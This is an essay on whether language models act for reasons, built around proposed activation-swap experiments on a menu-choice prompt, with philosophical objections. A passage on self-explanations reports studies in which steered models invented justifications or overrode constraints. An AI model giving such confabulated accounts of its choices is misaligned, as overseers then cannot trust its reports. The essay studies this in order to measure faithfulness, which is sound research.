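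The same internal finding can also support opposite conclusions about intention. Friedman and Duede discuss an argument that a model writing a couplet isn't committed to its planned rhyme, because an alternative rhyme also influences the line. They reply that people with firm plans often keep a second option open. We can't tell from the activations alone whether the model is committed to the rhyme.

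They therefore want researchers to begin by observing models in many settings, varying the instructions, prompts, available tools and earlier conversation. They compare this with research on electric fish, which sense their surroundings with electric fields. Scientists first studied the fish's brains using signals that affect the whole body. After watching the fish hunt, they tried the more local signals that prey produce and discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

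The argument is strong about attitudes, since the Texas swap works equally well whether the model believes that Dallas is in Texas or is going along with a story. It is weaker about which consideration produced an answer, because a model that uses the shortcut may behave just like one that goes through Texas. Friedman and Duede accept that internal methods have a role. Behaviour in varied settings is evidence about whether a model has a belief at all, and interventions help test whether that belief produced a particular answer.

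### Who the agent would be

Calling Texas "the model's" reason does not specify what "the model" refers to. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that questions about representation are mainly about the language model, while questions about action are mainly about the chatbot built on it. Both the language model and the chatbot could matter here, because a reason has to be represented and acted on.

The network is the obvious candidate for having the Texas representation, but all it ever does is predict the next token of a text. It is hard to say what other projects the network could use the representation for, so Evans's argument about the rat applies to it with some force.

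The other candidate is the assistant character that developers train the network to produce. This character at least appears to have different aims in different conversations. The network can represent something that is not among a character's reasons. Suppose a user asks for a story about a traveller who thinks Dallas is in Oklahoma, and so drives to Oklahoma City to see the state capitol. The network might represent Texas while it writes the traveller's lines, but Texas is no part of the traveller's reason for the trip. When the assistant speaks for itself, the network's representations and the assistant's apparent beliefs will usually agree, but researchers can't assume this.

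The assistant character has no activations apart from the network's. A state can belong to the assistant only if it affects what the assistant says and does in the way a belief would, across different topics and aims. A single forward pass can contain such a state, but observing one pass is not enough to show that the state has these effects.

Perhaps neither the network nor the assistant is an agent. As Drayson explains, some philosophers reserve the personal level for rational, reflective beings who can be held responsible for what they do, which seems to exclude infants and other animals as well as AI systems. On that view, Texas couldn't be anyone's reason, however widely the network used it. Most cognitive scientists mean something less demanding by "person" and will describe a rat as having personality traits. If this looser sense is enough, experiments can help determine whether Texas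 belongs to the model or only to one of its parts.

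## Experiments that would tell a reason from a mere causal step

If a model chooses dish B for the reason that the satay contains peanuts, the effect of its internal representation of peanuts should depend on whether peanuts count for or against the satay. They count against it when the guest has a peanut allergy, but not if the kitchen has left them out, and they count in its favour if the guest needs to eat some. A state that merely pushed the network away from the satay would do so in all three situations. Researchers could test for this difference by making the same internal change in several versions of the dinner request and comparing the effects.

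### One swap in five requests

Suppose the request begins with a menu that lists chicken satay as dish A and prawn toast as dish B. It then explains that peanuts give the guest an allergic rash and asks for a one-letter choice. The order matters because information in a forward pass never moves to earlier positions in the text. The vectors at the words "chicken satay" therefore can't contain any information about the guest, and they are identical in every version of the request that starts with the same menu.

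At those positions, the researchers replace "peanut" with "ginger", which is harmless to the guest. They leave the later mention of the allergy alone. They measure the model's preference for B in log-odds:

score = ln(P(B) ÷ P(A))

influence of the peanuts = score before the swap − score after it

Suppose the model gives B a probability of 95% before the swap and 60% after it. The log-odds are 2.9 and 0.4, so the influence is 2.5. Log-odds are better than percentages here because the same influence changes a percentage less when something else has nearly settled the choice. If the model already had a strong reason to choose A, an influence of 2.5 could raise the probability of B only from 1% to 11%.

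The table shows what two kinds of model would do in five versions of the request. All the numbers are invented.

| What follows the menu | Better dish | Influence, fixed association | Score before and after, sensitive model | Influence, sensitive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: peanuts give the guest a rash | B | 2.6 | 3.0, 0.4 | 2.6 |
| Reversed goal: the guest must eat peanuts for a supervised allergy test | A | 2.6 | −2.0, 0.4 | −2.4 |
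| Defeater: the kitchen has replaced the peanuts with sunflower seeds | Either | 2.6 | 0.5, 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Competing consideration: prawns could kill the guest | A | 2.6 | −2.1, −4.6 | 2.5 |
| Paraphrase: groundnuts bring the guest out in hives | B | 2.6 | 2.9, 0.4 | 2.5 |

If the association is fixed, a peanut representation at a dish counts against that dish by the same amount whatever else the request says. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) similarly describes steering (adding a direction to a model's activations) as shifting the log-odds of the model's belief in the steered concept by a constant amount for every input. For example, a "happy" direction should make a model behave more happily even when the text it reads isn't happy. But a constant shift in the belief that a dish contains peanuts could still affect the choice in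 opposite ways, depending on what the guest needs.

### Reversing the goal

In the original request, "contains peanuts" and "is dangerous" favour the same choice, so no result there can separate them. Joshi and colleagues compare this kind of problem to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at or weighing them won't reveal the difference, but a magnet will. Here, the request could instead involve a supervised allergy test, in which a patient eats a suspected allergen while medical staff watch. The peanuts now favour the satay, so the influence of "contains peanuts" should change sign if the model is sensitive to what the peanuts support.

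The reversal is also good evidence that the swap doesn't insert the answer itself. The same change to the same vectors would have to make B less likely in one request and more likely in the other, whereas a hidden trace of "choose A" would make B less likely in both.

The researchers would first have to check that the unaltered model chooses the satay for the test. A cautious model might avoid it because serving an allergen at dinner seems reckless, in which case a guest who loves peanuts would make a better example. The researchers should also try a request in which the guest is due for a milk allergy test. The influence should stay near 2.6, which would show that the word "test" doesn't cause the reversal.

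*Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), a study of moral judgement, comes near this design. It identified a direction in a Qwen model that distinguishes questions framed in terms of rules from those framed in terms of consequences. On permissive questions, steering along this direction raised the difference between the model's scores for two answers by an average of 2.0 when the question was about rules, but lowered it by 0.6 when it was about consequences. On prohibitive questions, the shifts were 2.9 and −1.4. The effect therefore depended on the question, but the direction captures the framing, so it is more like a standard for judging than a fact that the model judges by that standard. The peanut experiment would change the standard while keeping the fact the same.

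Claude's use of an implied country also comes close to such a test, since Claude may have to either name the country or avoid naming it. But *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that avoiding the name depended on the concept in earlier layers than giving the name did, so the same internal state may not have been used for both.

### Removing a consideration and outweighing it

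Because the kitchen uses sunflower seeds, the satay contains no peanuts. A different defeater would leave the peanuts in the dish but make them irrelevant, for instance if a doctor has established that the guest isn't allergic after all. The peanuts' influence on the model's choice should fall to about zero in both cases, but the second is more informative. In the first case, the influence may disappear because the model no longer represents the dish as containing peanuts. After the doctor's finding, the model should still represent the peanuts, but that representation should no longer affect its choice.

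The researchers would need to use a probe to confirm that "peanut" stayed readable until the answer. Otherwise, its loss of influence might mean only that the concept had faded. A concept can stay readable in Claude while having little influence. When the model continued a Spanish passage, "Spanish" stayed readable, but swapping it hardly affected the continuation. As a further control, the kitchen could replace the cucumber instead of the peanuts, which should leave the influence of "peanut" at its original level.

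Prawns that could kill the guest outweigh the case against the satay but don't cancel it. The peanuts should therefore keep their influence, even though the model now chooses A. A fixed association predicts this too, so the test can't separate the two columns of the table by itself, but it helps interpret the defeater. If the peanuts also lost their influence when the prawns were added, the model might just be ignoring the peanuts whenever something else favours A.

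Existing tests of defeat mostly measure the accuracy of models' answers. *DERELAB* (2026) generates conversations in which a model first draws a default conclusion and then receives evidence against it, as when someone learns that a bird is a penguin and stops assuming that it flies. A formal system determines the right conclusion at every turn. Across nine models, accuracy fell as the reasoning became more complex. *ArgGYM* (2026) splits the same ability into twelve tasks, such as finding what supports a claim, identifying what defeats it and revising the conclusion. Models often recovered much of an argument's structure without solving the whole task, and were less reliable when arguments interacted.

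The dinner request involves much simpler defeat than these benchmarks, so models' failures on the benchmarks don't predict failure on the request. Those failures do suggest testing each ability separately. If a model keeps avoiding the dish despite the sunflower seeds, it may have failed to infer that they replace the peanuts, or it may have inferred this but not used it.

*CURATe* (2024) tests competing considerations with a behavioural task similar to the dinner request. A user mentions a serious constraint, such as severe photosensitive epilepsy, and the conflicting preferences of someone close to them. The user later asks, without repeating the constraint, for an activity the two could do together. A good recommendation has to give the epilepsy more weight than the companion's wishes, but a model could produce the same recommendation from a fixed association between epilepsy and flashing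 lights.

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that adding a direction inside the model while it read a plain moral scenario shifted its preferences in much the same way as describing the extra context in words. Subtracting the direction when the scenario included the extra context weakened the effect of that context. Intervening inside the network can therefore raise or lower the influence of a contextual consideration. The peanut experiment would also need to show that this influence falls when the consideration loses its relevance, without an experimenter lowering it directly.

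### Changing the words but not the facts

The paraphrase tests whether the effect depends on particular words. If the network has only learned to avoid satay when "peanut" and "allergy" appear together, replacing them with "groundnuts" and "hives" should weaken the effect. Both explanations in the table predict that the effect will survive, so its survival would rule out this third explanation but would not help decide between those two.

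The same idea appears in a roadmap for testing moral competence, published in *Nature* by the philosopher Joshua May and researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities. May's example is lying to one's spouse, which is usually acceptable when planning a surprise party but no more acceptable on a Monday than on a Tuesday (UAB Reporter, 2026). A competent model's judgment of the lie should depend on whether a party is being planned, not on the day of the week.

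The roadmap also warns that models can give opposite answers to the same question when its format changes from multiple choice to a short open reply. The dinner experiment should therefore ask for the name of the dish in some runs and change the order of the dishes in others. Because the score measures the preference for the letter B, the influence should change sign when the satay moves from A to B on the menu. If the sign stayed the same, the swap would be affecting the preference for a letter and not a view about the dish.

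### Checking the swap

A failed swap could look like a successful defeater, since the influence would be near zero in both cases. Whether a swap works can depend on the method. When Huang and Wang tried to change a model's answer about a capital city, exchanging the directions for two country names left the answer at "Ottawa", but a different kind of replacement, with a larger set of directions, changed it to "Canberra". The researchers in the peanut experiment should choose their method using the original request and then apply it unchanged to the others. Otherwise they could keep adjusting it until each result matched the theory.

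A null result from one kind of intervention could be misleading, because another kind may still change what the model does. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b find its way through a small grid with a key and a locked door. They could predict fairly well from the model's activations how settled its choice of move was. When they added a direction associated with a particular move, the model switched to that move in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as with a random direction. But replacing the activations at the last 12 tokens of its reasoning redirected the model in 20.8% of cases.

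Changes to the written reasoning worked much better. When Okcu and colleagues added a sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct, the model always switched if its confidence in the move it eventually made was below 70%. It still switched in 62.5% of cases when that confidence was at least 95%. The researchers conclude that their edits to the activations gave little control, not that the model made no use of the information there.

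The dinner experiment can include a similar comparison with text, by replacing "chicken satay" with "ginger chicken" on the menu to see how much the choice changes when the dish really has no peanuts. Comparing that change with the effect of the internal swap also shows how much of the menu's influence bypasses the swapped representation. If the rewritten menu lowers the score from 3.0 to 0.4 but the internal swap lowers it only to 1.5, the remaining 1.1 reaches the answer by another route. The network might associate the word "satay" directly with allergy warnings, or it might retrieve the peanuts again at a later position. Repeating the swap at later positions would help distinguish these explanations.

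The peanut direction could also carry a general sense of danger. *Echoes of Deeds* (2026), which studies how a record of good or bad conduct affects a model's later choices, uses a control that would help here. It compares its moral direction with one built from records that were favourable but unrelated to morality, applying both at the same places and with the same strength. For the dinner request, researchers could build a "danger" direction from hazards such as loose wires and wet floors, and add it at the satay. If it had the same effects as the peanut direction in all five versions, the experiment would not have separated peanuts from danger in general.

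Finally, each version should change as little else as possible. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) uses a visual puzzle as an example. If the relation between the objects changes together with their number and layout, nobody can tell which change altered the answer. Sion adds that researchers should write down in advance what each comparison holds fixed, which simpler explanation it excludes, and the strongest claim it would allow.

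### Whether the stated reason follows the swap

People who act for a reason can often say what it was. To test whether a model's explanation changes with the concept, researchers could edit its internal representations to place the peanuts in the prawn toast instead of the satay, then ask it to explain its choice. If it chose the satay and said that the prawn toast contained peanuts, its explanation would match the altered representation and contradict both the menu and the model's background knowledge.

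This is technically plausible, because Claude's reports and inferences seem to draw on some of the same representations. When the model had to name an item it had been asked to think of, swapping the J-space part of the item's representation put the replacement item among its five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the much larger remainder did so in only 5%. The J-space part had also produced most of the effect on two-hop questions.

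A matching explanation would still be weak evidence by itself. The model writes the explanation in later forward passes, which can use the altered vectors to construct a justification without any record of how the model made the choice. The defeaters are a better test, because after the doctor rules out the allergy, the model still represents the peanuts but they no longer affect its choice, so it shouldn't give them as its reason. Across all the versions, its explanations should depend on whether the peanuts influenced the choice, not just on whether they were present.

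*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) makes a similar comparison by changing the prompt. In its example, a model judges a sentence about Jordan staying late to finish a colleague's report, and then the same sentence with "secretly" added. The model's explanation is faithful if it mentions the secrecy when that word changed the judgement and leaves it out when it didn't. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether explanations help an observer predict the model's answers to slightly different questions, and finds that they do. An observer who reads "because the satay contains peanuts" should be able to predict what the model will choose if the kitchen replaces the peanuts.

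Other results are less encouraging. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), researchers steered two reasoning models toward a different decision on a test of tool use. Both models changed their decisions more than 53% of the time, and when they did, they mostly invented support for the new decision or overrode a constraint. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) steered models toward wrong answers and found both confabulated reasoning and reasoning that did not support the conclusion. Hallucinations became relatively more common as the steering got stronger. The swap in the peanut experiment should therefore be no stronger than necessary. An explanation that cites a new fault in dish B would count against the matched report, even if it sounded sensible.

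The wording of a question about reasons also matters. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) found that changing the framing could change what models reported about their own state, even when that state stayed the same. Researchers should therefore ask for the reason in several ways and look for what the answers have in common.

The best evidence that models can report what influences their choices comes from Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues' *Self-Interpretability* (2025). They invented 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat, and gave each one random weights for five attributes, such as ceiling height. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker, without stating the weights. Afterwards, they had the models make new choices and, in separate conversations that involved no choice, report how much each attribute mattered.

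The reported weights correlated with the weights the models actually used (r = 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model). Before fine-tuning, the models' reports had correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01 with those weights, so common sense can't explain the result. Training on correct reports for half the decision-makers raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. The models could therefore report something about how they would choose, but the experiment doesn't show that a report and a choice came from the same internal state, or that a model could report which attribute determined a particular choice.

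### Why the concept came to control the choice

On Dretske's account, it also matters whether the peanut state came to control choices during training because it indicated peanuts. With ordinary training data, this is almost impossible to determine, because peanuts, menu warnings and the names of certain dishes occur together so often.

Researchers could tell a reason from a mere causal step by inventing an ingredient and fine-tuning two copies of a model on stories about guests who react badly to some dishes. In the first copy's stories, guests react to dishes that contain the ingredient, whether or not the menu has a warning. In the second copy's stories, they react to dishes with a warning, whether or not those dishes contain the ingredient. Both copies would also learn which dishes contain it. If the internal state that represents the ingredient came to control choices only in the first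 copy, its control would depend on what it had indicated during training. Researchers could also save the model at regular intervals to see whether the state became a reliable sign of the ingredient before it began to affect choices.

Plunkett and colleagues have carried out part of this. They know why ceiling height came to matter to their models, because they generated the choices from which the models learned it. The weights that the models learned correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 and 0.87. However, they didn't look for the internal states that carried the attributes. Ceiling height also came to matter because it helped predict Macbeth's choices, not because of anything good about high ceilings. Similarly, a model given the dinner request might avoid peanuts because a careful host in its training data would do so, and not in order to protect the guest.

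### Only a more complicated cause?

Even if a model passes all of these tests, a sceptic could still say that they show only a more complicated causal link. Instead of always leading from peanuts to avoiding the dish, the link operates when there is an allergy, reverses when there is a supervised test and switches off when the kitchen changes the recipe. On this view, any further test would add another condition to the link without turning a cause into a reason.

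The sceptic is right that the tests reveal only causal structure, but this is true of any experiment on a person too. A host's neurons cause them to avoid the satay, and the way those neurons are connected makes the host sensitive to allergies, recipes and medical tests. If no causal structure could amount to acting for a reason, it would be hard to see how the host acts for one. So the objection doesn't show that models lack reasons unless the sceptic can identify something that people have and the model's structure lacks.

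Blake-Turner's *Acting and believing on the basis of reasons* sets out a theory on which an agent acts on a consideration when the action manifests a disposition to treat it as a reason. Someone with that disposition will tend to give the consideration when asked why they acted, to stop if they get evidence that it is false, and to stop if they get evidence that it doesn't support the action. The matched report, the sunflower seeds and the doctor's diagnosis test for these three tendencies in turn. On this theory, rational sensitivity may consist in having the right complicated structure.

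The structure could still be either a general ability or a list of special cases. A list with a separate entry for every combination of 20 yes-or-no facts would need more than a million entries. A network that represents the facts separately and combines them needs far fewer parts and can handle new combinations. The dinner experiment could test for this ability by combining its versions. If the guest must eat peanuts for a test but the kitchen has replaced them, their influence should be close to zero, not −2.4. If a model had learned the reversal and the defeater as two special cases, we would have no reason to expect this result.

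Even consistent success wouldn't identify a unique mechanism. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* gives this warning about patterns of behaviour in general. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish an explanation that reproduces a network's outputs from one that also matches its internal steps. The five versions mainly test outputs under one intervention. Patching further states, such as those for the guest's aim, would help show how the network combines the facts.

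A model can also have a disposition without acting from it on a particular occasion. Blake-Turner borrows the example of a fragile vase that falls and shatters, but only because a demon zaps it as it lands. The vase's fragility didn't cause it to break. Likewise, a model could be sensitive to peanuts in general and still choose prawn toast this time because of a shortcut from "satay". Researchers therefore have to measure shortcuts on the same prompt as the choice they want to explain.

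Blake-Turner notes that critics find this theory close to circular, because distinguishing a real manifestation of the disposition from behaviour that merely fits it may require already knowing what it is to act for a reason. The tests can be useful before we know that, just as doctors can test for a disease before anyone has a full theory of it. But the tests can't show that the theory is correct.

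### Disagreements that no result would settle

Some philosophers would not accept the experiment as the right kind of evidence. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block argues that two systems could behave identically in every possible situation and still differ in intelligence because of how they process information. His best-known example is a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up stored replies. *Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that the machine is not intelligent because of its linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner workings. If Block is right, researchers have to look inside a model to know whether it has reasons, but if inner workings are irrelevant, the swaps are at best a convenient way to learn about behaviour.

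Philosophers also disagree about whether a reason has to be a cause. Mantel, in *Normative Competence Account*, holds that an action can track a reason through the agent's dispositions without any causal connection between the reason and the action. On that view, the pattern across the five requests would matter more than the effect of any one swap. Blake-Turner discusses Kieran Setiya's proposal that believing something on a certain basis is just believing it and believing that the basis is evidence for it. If so, the Dallas swap would not test whether Texas is the model's reason for believing the answer is Austin, because it could be the reason even if the belief about Texas had no effect on the belief about Austin.

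Any result in the table would also be compatible with Boghossian's claim that machines can't infer because nobody holds them responsible for their reasoning, and with the view that only a conscious being can have reasons. Someone who holds either view can accept that the peanuts influence the choice exactly as a reason should, and still deny that they are the model's reason.

Butterfill raises a related difficulty about awareness. Some behaviour responds intelligently to information although the agent cares only about the outcome, and its apparent concern with rationality is "entirely nature's doing". In a model, training could produce the same appearance. A model that avoids peanuts, seeks them out for a supervised test and ignores them once the kitchen has replaced them might fit this description. To meet Butterfill's stricter standard, it would also have to be aware of the peanuts as a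 reason. A matched report would be some evidence of such awareness, but a model can learn to say "because" without being aware of anything as a reason.
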